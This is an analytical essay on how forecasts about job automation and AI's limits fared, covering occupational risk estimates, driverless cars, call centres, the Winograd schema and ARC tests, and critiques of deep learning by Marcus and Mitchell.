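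Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which workers reported their tasks. They estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a probability for each worker rather than each occupation. With the same 70 per cent cut-off, only about 9 per cent of American workers were at high risk. Shop assistants show why the result changed so much. Frey and Osborne had given them a 92 per cent probability of automation, but only 4 per cent of those in the survey worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

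This corrects the idea that whole occupations would disappear, and it fits Bessen's finding that automation rarely abolishes one. But it isn't independent evidence about what machines can do, because the new estimates started from Frey and Osborne's. It also assumes that talking to people protects a job, yet many shop assistants who talked to customers all day lost work to websites, where customers didn't need to talk to anyone.

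Neither percentage can be checked against outcomes. Frey and Osborne didn't specify a period, though they suggested it might end as late as 2033, and the 9 per cent has no date. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is easier to check. They expected computers to replace mainly low-paid, low-skilled workers in the near future, not scientists, engineers or managers. They put the probability of automation at 95 per cent for landscapers and groundskeepers, 5 per cent for mathematicians and 4 per cent for application software developers. By late 2026 AI models were proving new theorems and writing a great deal of software, but people still did nearly all landscaping and groundskeeping work.

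Frey and Osborne were wrong partly because they thought a creative machine would need someone to state "our creative values" clearly enough to encode them. Models instead learned what people like from examples, using the same technology that Frey and Osborne expected to transform other work. They did see this possibility for software, writing elsewhere in the paper that algorithms might learn to write programs from large databases of code, and that software engineers' work might soon be largely computerisable. That is hard to reconcile with their 4 per cent estimate for software developers.

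### How the list of safe work turned out

For each nonroutine task on the 2003 list, we need to judge separately the claim that machines could not do it and the implication that people would keep the jobs. Autor and colleagues gave no date for either. The probabilities of automation are Frey and Osborne's estimates for the closest occupation.

| Nonroutine task in 2003 | Probability in 2013 | Machines cannot do it | People keep the jobs |
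|---|---|---|---|
| Testing hypotheses | Mathematicians, 5% | Held for a time | Held |
| Medical diagnosis | Physicians, 0.4% | Held for a time | Held |
| Legal writing | Lawyers, 4% | Held for a time | Held |
| Persuading and selling | Shop assistants, 92% | Held for a time | Held |
| Managing others | Chief executives, 2% | Held | Held |
| Truck driving | Heavy truck drivers, 79% | Held for a time | Held |
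| Janitorial work | Janitors, 66% | Held | Held |

The conclusions about diagnosis and persuasion rest on tests that favoured the AI more than ordinary work would. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its best configuration diagnosed about 85 per cent of them correctly, against 20 per cent for a group of experienced doctors. But the doctors had to work without colleagues or reference books, and published cases leave out problems such as patients forgetting to mention a symptom. In an experiment on online debates that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published the same year, GPT-4 had some personal information about its opponent. When the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one about 64 per cent of the time. Frey and Osborne had written that machines would soon take over legal writing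 and truck driving but not persuasion.

Chatbots can draft contracts and legal arguments, although judges have fined lawyers who filed drafts citing invented cases. Robots scrub the floors of many airports and supermarkets, but janitors also empty bins, unblock toilets and notice leaks.

Some work that the economists considered routine lasted longer than they might have expected. They listed "picking or sorting" as routine, but warehouses still employ large numbers of people to pick varied goods off shelves. Frey and Osborne describe how Kiva Systems, a robotics company that Amazon bought, put barcode stickers on warehouse floors so that its robots could track their location. The robots could then bring the shelves to the pickers, who no longer had to walk to them but still had to pick the goods.

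Frey and Osborne's high-risk group has a mixed record too. Telemarketers were at the top of their list, with a 99 per cent risk, and their number in the United States has fallen by more than half since 2013. But the number of heavy truck drivers rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million in the decade after 2013. Four of the five occupations on the 1955 list of safe work were also in the high-risk group, and all four have survived so far.

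### The left turn

Driving is the best test of these arguments because forecasters on both sides made clear claims about it. Levy and Murnane had good evidence in 2004 that driving was hard to automate. In March that year, the Pentagon's research agency held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. Even without traffic, the most successful vehicle got stuck after about seven miles.

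Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In October 2010 Google announced that several Toyota Priuses it had modified to drive themselves had already covered 140,000 miles on public roads. In *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2014) called Levy and Murnane's book by far the best research on the subject when it came out, and used its driving example to show how quickly technology could overturn a careful conclusion.

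That was premature in 2010, when every Google car had a person behind the wheel, ready to take over. The cars could usually drive themselves, but an employer who wants to do without a driver needs a machine that can also be trusted when something unusual happens.

Carmakers and technology companies made the opposite mistake and expected self-driving cars too soon. In 2013 Nissan promised several commercially viable self-driving models by 2020. In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis the following year, with more than a million cars on the road that could do the job. Both forecasts were wrong. Frey and Osborne's claim that truck driving would "soon" be automated was also wrong, if "soon" means within a decade.

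Left turns proved as hard as Levy and Murnane had said. Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer at Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, said in Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* that "understanding people is hard." He explained that the car has to find a gap in the traffic and judge whether an approaching driver will slow down. Sometimes it also has to edge forward to show that it needs room, without committing to the turn.

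Waymo's engineers solved this by taking situations from real roads and varying them in simulation, rather than by writing down everything a good driver knows. They changed the number of lanes, the speed of the other vehicles and how accommodating the other drivers were. According to Popular Science, Waymo's software drove 10 million simulated miles a day. The engineers could run a rare situation thousands of times and check that improving the car's driving in one situation had not made it worse in another.

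Waymo also made the task easier by giving its cars detailed three-dimensional maps and opening its service one city at a time. Frey and Osborne had noted that storing a map of the road network on board greatly simplifies navigation. A map makes a car's route more predictable, somewhat as track does for a locomotive, but the car must still react to unexpected events, such as a child running into the road.

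In October 2020 Waymo opened a ride service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. The claim that machines could not drive in traffic had held for about sixteen years. By February 2026 Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and it soon expanded to others. In China, Baidu had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by the end of October 2025. Both services are a small part of the industry. Uber alone arranged about 270 million trips a week in 2025, nearly all with human drivers.

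Waymo's safety record is good. A 2025 study compared its cars, over 56.7 million driverless miles, with human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries, and 96 per cent fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections, where left turns happen. Waymo's own researchers did the study, but the crash reports are public. The study covered too few miles to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. American drivers kill somebody roughly once in every 80 million miles, so even ordinary drivers would be expected to have fewer than one fatal crash in 56.7 million.

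People still help with the situations nobody planned for. When a Waymo car's software is uncertain what to do, the car can send a question to a remote worker, who gives advice but does not steer. The company told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 of these workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if the cars don't all need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. The cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they often requested confirmation first. So many requests came at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood still in the road.

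Trucks are further behind. Aurora, an American company, began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the request of the truck's manufacturer. The sociologist Karen Levy (2021) thought that machine learning had created a new threat to people in nonroutine jobs, because a task no longer had to be defined as clearly to be automated. But she didn't expect truckers to disappear soon. According to a review in Phenomenal World (2022), she thought the most likely medium-term outcome was a mixture of human and machine, because truckers do many safety-critical things besides steering. Her prediction has held so far.

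### Call centres, freelance projects and software

Levy and Murnane's book includes an early warning about office work. In June 2003 a General Electric technician arrived to mend an ice-maker and apologised for having had to ring for directions, because the work order gave no street address. Levy and Murnane explain that speech recognition software had taken the call, though the technician blamed a call centre that had just moved from India to Costa Rica. The software could work out that the fault was in the ice-maker and book a visit, but it could not yet understand an address. The company had automated the call anyway and left the technician to find out the address.

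Employment in call centres kept growing for another twenty years. In October 2026, Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The fall began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who left call centres found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

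The timing suggests that chatbots are part of the cause but does not prove it, since firms also hire fewer people when business is slow. In the Philippines, however, which has one of the world's largest call-centre industries, the industry's association counted about 60,000 additional workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). That figure also covers other outsourced office work. Both reports could be right if rich countries are cutting staff and sending some of the remaining work abroad. So far, there has been no collapse in jobs of the kind that chatbots' fluency might suggest.

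The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test of whether AI can do a whole job. In October 2025 researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The projects had taken a person about 29 hours on average. Each AI agent got the same instructions and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the result. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

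Agents have become much more capable since then, so the result is better evidence of how projects fail than of how many would fail now. Many of the agents handed in corrupted or incomplete files, or drawings of a house that did not match from one view to the next. An agent may do most of a project well and still produce something no client would pay for, which supports Arntz and colleagues' point that a job is a bundle of tasks. The projects left out work that requires talking with the client, which probably made the test easier for the agents.

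Programming is the office job that AI has changed most. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose a new release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and 64 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and talking to users. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, coding takes 13 hours and the release takes 77, so the team can produce about 30 per cent more releases. Even if coding took no time, the team could produce only 56 per cent more. To go further, AI has to speed up the other 64 hours of work, and it is already doing some of the reviewing and testing.

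### Does adoption have to be slow?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a general account of such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, making useful products, and the slow process in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. They expect the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came almost forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor.

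Unlike the reassurance economists gave in 2003, this one doesn't depend on machines lacking any particular ability, and it implies only that automation will be slow, not that jobs are safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as with Waymo's cautious expansion. But most of the delay in driving came earlier, between 2004 and 2020, when companies were eager to deploy driverless cars and had the money to do it, but didn't have a car that drove well enough.

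One objection is that AI needs no power stations or new factories. Anyone with a phone can use a chatbot, and hundreds of millions of people started using one within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that using a product differs from relying on it. In an August 2024 survey, about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Their answer was fair in 2024 but is weaker for programmers now.

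Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI companies can use their own models for research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. If this speeds up AI progress, the slow spread of today's products through the economy is a poor guide to how fast later ones will spread.

The disagreement depends partly on how general AI agents are. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor because a motor can only turn a shaft. A new employee rarely makes a firm rebuild anything, because she can read the old files, ask colleagues what they meant and work around a broken system. An AI agent that could do the same would require much less reorganisation than electricity did, so the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast firms would adopt it. The agents of 2025 could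 not adapt in this way, as the unusable freelance projects show.

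## What happened when common sense and generality were turned into tests?

An AI agent can fail a freelance project for many reasons, so its failure doesn't reveal whether it lacks common sense, flexibility or something else. Some researchers have tried to test these abilities separately. A good test specifies in advance what a machine has to do, so a claim that machines can't do it can be proved wrong. Two of these tests became famous, one for common sense and one for learning new things from a few examples. Machines now do about as well as people on both, and researchers disagree about what that proves.

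### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of Winograd schemas, pairs of almost identical sentences in which one pronoun refers to different things. He named them after Terry Winograd, who had used such a pair in a 1972 thesis. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Most readers don't notice the ambiguity because they use what they know about size, as they do with Bar-Hillel's box in the pen.

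In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern explained why they expected word statistics to be of little use. Counting how often "big" appears near "trophy" and near "suitcase" would help little, because either object can be big or small. The two sentences in a pair have different answers, so any clue in the wording they share is wrong for one of them. The test would use one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a program that always picked the nearer noun would score about 50 per cent. They rejected a pair in which a racing car zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. Word statistics could give the answer there, since people write about fast racing cars far more often than fast school buses.

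"The Winograd Schema Challenge" claimed that anything that passed its test would very probably be behaving in a way that "we would say shows thinking in people". The paper allowed any method, but it described writing down everyday knowledge and having a program reason from it, as Cyc's engineers were doing, as the most likely way to pass.

At first the test looked as hard as they had hoped. The only contest took place in July 2016 and began with 60 pronoun questions, most of them from books. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report on the contest's web page that the best program got 58 per cent right, so nobody won a prize and the second round, which was to use real Winograd schemas, never took place. People usually get more than 90 per cent on such questions.

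Three years later, programs had nearly beaten the test. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that one program scored 72.5 per cent on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and another scored 90.1 per cent that November. Both were language models that had learned from huge amounts of text and then had extra training on pronoun questions, without anyone writing down facts about everyday objects such as suitcases.

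### A bigger test with fewer clues

The researchers whose program scored 90.1 per cent doubted that such scores meant much. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that people who write these questions unknowingly leave clues in them. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of new questions, then searched them automatically for clues.

1. A language model turned each question into a list of numbers.
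2. The researchers trained 64 simple programs, each on a different random selection of questions, to guess the answers from the numbers alone.
3. They removed questions that at least three-quarters of the programs guessed correctly, up to 500 at a time.
4. They repeated this until there were few such questions left to remove.

One of the removed questions was whether "them" means the balls or the blocks in a sentence about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting. A program can answer it by matching "loved" with "exciting", since both are positive words, without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

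People got 94 per cent of the WinoGrande questions right, while the best model at the time got 79.1 per cent. By 2021 a newer model had reached 91.3 per cent.

### Had the programs learned common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues did not think that passing the original test showed common sense, although two of the group, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to design it. They wrote that they had been wrong to assume that a program needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Large language models still made absurd mistakes on other tasks, and programs that chose the right answer often couldn't pick the right explanation for it.

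Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about what it would take to win at chess, had warned Davis by email in February 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, had guessed that a smart graduate student could find a way to pass, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the program that scored 72.5 per cent.

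Such a result may mean that the programs have gained some common sense, or that the test never measured it. One way to find out is to change the questions slightly, because someone who understands a sentence should also understand a small variation on it.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Back to Square One* with RoBERTa, a language model trained on WinoGrande. It got 89.7 per cent of the original sentences right, but got both sentences right in only 79.4 per cent of the pairs. These figures imply that RoBERTa made 28 mistakes, each in a different pair. Since the two sentences of a pair have opposite answers, it must have given both the same answer in those 28 pairs, as if the word that changes the meaning had made no difference.

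The researchers also deleted both nouns, which left nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A person could only guess which noun "it" meant, but RoBERTa chose correctly 60.7 per cent of the time. The sentences therefore contained some clues that had nothing to do with understanding, but far too few to explain a score of 90 per cent.

Elazar and colleagues' most damaging finding was that language models with no extra training on pronoun questions did no better than guessing on the stricter scoring. The models had to fill in the word that differs between the two sentences, such as "large" or "small". Elazar and colleagues concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from practising on thousands of similar questions, which can't cover everything that people know about the world.

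This objection applies less to GPT-3, a much larger model from 2020, which scored 88.3 per cent without that kind of practice. But its training text contained some of the test sentences. Levesque and colleagues had said that their test depended on nobody posting the answers online, yet Davis had put the collection on a public web page. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) report in *WinoWhat* that one widely used body of training text contains 58 per cent of the collection.

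Leaked answers are not the whole explanation. Gevers and colleagues reworded the WinoGrande questions so that the missing word came at the end, and all ten models they tested did worse. The largest version of Llama 2, released in 2023, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. They found little sign that the models had memorised the original questions, few of which had appeared online. However, some of the drop may come from a change in scoring that the rewording required. They scored the original questions by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the words after the gap, and the reworded ones by comparing the probabilities it gave to each answer.

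These studies show that a score of 90 per cent in 2019 made the programs look much more sensible than they were. But even on the stricter scoring, RoBERTa got three times as many pairs right as guessing would, so the studies don't show that the programs had learned nothing.

In 2022, Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a better test might be to have a machine read a long document and answer questions about it in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Chatbots now do both every day, but they began to do so several years after machines passed the test. The claim that passing the test would show that a machine could think turned out to be wrong, even though machines later gained much of the ability the test was meant to detect.

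### Intelligence as learning from little

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, thought that testing machines on particular skills was a mistake. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that engineers can give a system as much skill as they like by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. He instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

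He also gave a mathematical version. Without its weights and averages, the formula for a single task is:

intelligence = difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Difficulty is how far the task goes beyond the examples the learner has seen. To use invented figures, suppose two programs become equally good at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. One needs only 0.1 of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.1), or 3. The other needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or 1. They would get the same mark on an ordinary exam, but on Chollet's measure the first is three times as intelligent at this task.

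The definition suits arguments about generality well because it separates flexibility from a large stock of skills. But it does not cover everything people mean by intelligence. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that such a "sprawling intuitive notion" comes down to efficient learning.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the shortest possible program for a task, and no general method exists for finding it. So Chollet also designed a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Like the Winograd schemas, it measures the ability only indirectly.

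### Working through an ARC puzzle

Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how Chollet made 1,000 of these tasks by hand. The tasks involve no language and need only basic ideas about objects, shapes and numbers.

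In one of the public tasks, the first grid of each pair is three squares by three, and the second is nine by nine.

1. One of the small grids has yellow squares in its two top corners and in the middle of its bottom row. The rest is black.
2. The large grid beside it divides into nine blocks, each the size of the small grid. Three blocks contain a copy of the small grid, and the others are black.
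3. The copies are in the two top corners and in the middle of the bottom row, just where the yellow squares were. The rule is to replace every coloured square with a copy of the whole grid.
4. The test grid has six orange squares. The answer therefore has six copies with six orange squares each, which makes 36 orange squares out of 81.

People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC task. Each task has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one would not help with the next.

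### Three versions of the test

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test and has replaced it twice. The latest scores in this table come from ARC Prize's *Results*, as of 20 November 2026.

| Version | Introduced | How people did | Early AI score | Best AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Solved 62% of attempts in trials | 24% (2025 contest) | 95.8% |
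| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two in ten testers finished each game | 0.5% (at launch) | 100% |

The first version remained unsolved for about five years. The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams scored about 20 per cent by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models grew enormously over the next few years, but their scores hardly improved. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 5 per cent.

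In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which worked through problems in writing before it answered, scored 75.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It made six attempts at each task, which cost about $26 a task. With 1,024 attempts at each task, it scored 87.5 per cent, but the cost rose to about $4,560 a task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task.

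ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of grid, but its rules combine several steps, and people need about five minutes for each task. Before the test was launched, Chollet estimated from early results that o3 might score under 30 per cent, while a smart person would score over 95 per cent. OpenAI eventually released a different version of o3, which scored only about 3 per cent. Scores then rose quickly. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a program, built on several existing models, that scored 72.9 per cent at about $39 a task. By July 2026 an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, had scored 92.5 per cent.

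ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games instead of puzzles. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the scoring divides the number of actions people take to finish a level by the number the machine takes, then squares the result. If people need 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it gets (10 ÷ 20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. This makes it hard to score well by trying everything.

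When the ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 96 per cent of levels the model used fewer actions than the median person who had finished them. ARC Prize had expected machines to need more exploration than people even after they learned to finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months.

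People were still much cheaper. The run cost almost $19,000 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing.

ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. No one person had to finish them all. In the trials for ARC-AGI-2, which included many puzzles left out of the final test, 407 people succeeded in 62 per cent of their attempts, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The best models now do better than a typical member of the public on all three versions.

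### What did the ARC scores measure?

As with the Winograd schemas, training on similar tasks explains some of the rise. OpenAI had trained the o3 that ARC Prize tested on three-quarters of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with. Google's Gemini 3 later showed signs of having seen ARC tasks in training. The tasks store each colour as a number, and ARC Prize's instructions to the model mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet in its written reasoning Gemini 3 correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

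The foundation suspects that companies have, on purpose or not, trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. This is easy to do, because a model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and learn from the ones it got right. After millions of puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would be new to it. By Chollet's definition, such a model has gained skill through experience and is not necessarily more intelligent.

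*PotARCin* (2026) applies a stricter check by testing whether a model that finds a rule can then use it in closely related puzzles. The games are another stricter check, and many models that do well on the puzzles do poorly on them. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but 2.55 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on the puzzles and 7.78 per cent on the games.

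The games also require a good memory, so a low score may mean that a model forgot what it had learned about a game, rather than that it had only learned to do puzzles and couldn't learn the game. How much a model remembers depends partly on the harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in ARC Prize's standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning.

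A harness can also contain help that works only on particular games. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of another game, but still scored zero on a different one. GPT-6 Astra's result is more impressive because its harness was not built for these games, and ARC Prize had kept the 55 games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones. The score doesn't rule out that the model had been trained on many other games of the same general kind.

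The best evidence that models gained some generality comes from outside ARC. Reasoning in writing, the method behind o3's success on ARC, also made models much better at mathematics and programming. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that methods developed for ARC have worked in mathematics competitions. These gains would be unlikely if the models had learned only how to solve coloured puzzles.

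### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, complained that each time someone got a computer to do something clever, "there was a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". People often call this moving the goalposts, meaning that critics choose a test because machines fail it and then drop it as soon as a machine passes.

Chollet replied that the complaint confuses a skill with the ability to acquire it. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must be good at learning and can probably learn other things too, but a chess program may be unable to learn at all. If machines can pass a test without the ability it was meant to measure, researchers should replace the test.

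This is a good reason to replace a test, but a critic who can always ask for another one can never be proved wrong, so it matters what critics say before the result is known. Hofstadter said in advance that solving Winograd schemas would not show understanding. Davis and Morgenstern had said nearly the opposite and changed their standard after programs succeeded, though they admitted it and gave good reasons. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, so it was consistent when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra an AGI.

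In December 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Such tasks are getting harder to create. Models took about five years to get close to the top of ARC-AGI-1, at most sixteen months for ARC-AGI-2 and less than six months for ARC-AGI-3. Chollet's condition may be close to being met if only tasks on a screen count, but there are still plenty of physical tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, such as tidying a stranger's kitchen.

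ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. These abilities are important, but most people can't invent something important or design a better AI model. Chollet's 2024 standard for AGI was based on tasks that are easy for ordinary people, so denying that a machine was an AGI because it failed such a test would raise that standard.

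## How have predictions about the limits of deep learning fared?

Most of the programs that did well on these tests used deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large numbers of examples. It became the leading method in AI after 2012, when one such network easily beat its rivals at recognising objects in photographs. Several well-known researchers predicted that the method would not lead to general intelligence, and some gave examples that anyone could later try on a newer model.

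Critics can use the same failure to support claims of very different strength. Suppose a model can't add four-digit numbers. Scaling, which means making the model larger and training it on more data, may fix this. A critic who said only that the old model couldn't add these numbers was then right, but one who said that scaling couldn't help was wrong. If only a new way of training fixes the problem, the critic of scaling was right, but anyone who said that neural networks could never add was wrong.

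### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, who disputed Huang's announcement of AGI, has made such predictions since the start. In 2012 he wrote in The New Yorker that deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. He argued that it had no way to represent causes and no obvious way to draw logical inferences, and he expected it to have trouble with abstract ideas such as "sibling". In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) judged that many of these concerns were still valid and added that the method "may well be approaching a wall".

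In "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (2018), Gary Marcus listed ten problems and worded nine of them as limits of deep learning "thus far". He thought many of them arose because neural networks could fill in gaps between their training examples but not go beyond them. He had tested this in 1997 with a small network that only had to repeat the number it received.

1. The network received each number as binary digits, with one input for each digit, and had one output for each digit of its answer.
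2. Marcus trained it only on even numbers. In binary these end in 0, so the last input and the last output were always off.
3. Training adjusts a connection only if its input is on. The network therefore learned nothing about the last input, and it learned to keep the last output off.
4. When Marcus gave it 15, which is 1111 in binary, it answered 14, which is 1110.

A person would have noticed that the answer was always the same as the question. Marcus thought the networks of 2018 had the same weakness. In one experiment he described, researchers added an irrelevant sentence to passages that models had to answer questions about, and the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

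Some of Marcus's examples of what deep learning couldn't do were soon out of date. He had made up the word "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21, and pointed out that people can use it as soon as they hear the definition, while deep learning had no mechanism for this. In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, such as "farduddle" for jumping up and down very fast, and it used them correctly in new sentences. Marcus also wrote that "no training set will tell us" how to free a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle, but chatbots now give sensible instructions for doing so.

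This could mean that newer networks go beyond their examples, or that they have so many examples that little is left outside them. There is evidence for both. Training text now covers most of what people ask about. But in 2022 researchers at Anthropic found parts of language models that locate an earlier occurrence of a word and copy whatever came after it, even in random sequences the model has never seen. That is much closer to a general rule for copying than anything Marcus's network learned.

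Marcus's description of the networks of 2018 was mostly accurate. He was also right that people would still be unable to fully trust a network's answers or see how it reached them. If the "wall" was a forecast that progress would soon stall, it was wrong, though he hedged it with "may well".

He also wrote that "we need to look to different kinds of solutions" to reach AGI, and recommended combining neural networks with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Today's models often run code or use proof checkers, and he can fairly call these combinations hybrids. But in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by reasoning in ordinary language without such tools. This result disproves any claim that neural networks need separate symbolic machinery to reason at that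 level.

### The dry cleaner and the grape juice

In January 2020 Marcus published an essay about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He had it complete short passages. In one, the writer has left some clothes at the dry cleaner's, hasn't collected them, and asks where they are. GPT-2's completion put them at the writer's mother's house. That August he and Ernest Davis tried GPT-3. In their most famous example, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and are very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, you drink it and die.

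Marcus wrote that GPT-2, "without a clear sense of what concepts mean", tended to give highly unreliable answers. Years later, a commenter who was apparently Marcus asked on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, which of his claims had been wrong. He wrote that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations (confident false statements) or reasoning, and that this still seemed true. A reader replied by quoting the remark about GPT-2 and said newer models handled all the examples Marcus had given alongside it perfectly well.

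GPT-3 had the same basic design as GPT-2 but was more than a hundred times larger, and it correctly answered many of the questions put to GPT-2. Scaling therefore fixed many of the mistakes that Marcus had attributed to a lack of meaning. The later claim about reasoning has better support. GPT-4o was much stronger than GPT-3 but still did badly on the ARC puzzles, and scores rose sharply only after OpenAI trained models to work through problems in writing. In February 2025 Marcus published a commentary, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, whose headline included the words "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". That was true, but training models to work through problems in writing is still deep learning.

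### Was GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence?

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell criticised a more basic assumption, that success at one task brings researchers closer to general intelligence. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) noted that people had called Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, and GPT-3 first steps towards it. She repeated a comparison by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert's brother, who had said this was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

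Mitchell was right about Deep Blue, which contributed little to today's general models, but wrong about GPT-3. OpenAI built the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, by further training a descendant of GPT-3, with much of the training based on people's judgements of its answers.

By 2021, GPT-3 could already translate, summarise and write simple programs. It had picked up these abilities by learning to predict text, although nobody had built it for any of them. By contrast, Deep Blue, which was built for chess, could not play draughts. Mitchell's argument works well for a system that does one thing, but it would have been more useful with a test for telling such systems from those that pick up other abilities as they learn.

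Her forecasts were cautious. She left open whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding "or whether something more fundamental is missing". About eighteen months before ChatGPT, she named conversational companions among the technologies that were proving much harder than people had expected. She thought AI's cycle of "springs and winters", periods of excitement followed by collapses in funding, was likely to continue. There has been no winter since, but she gave no date, so the forecast is too vague to score.

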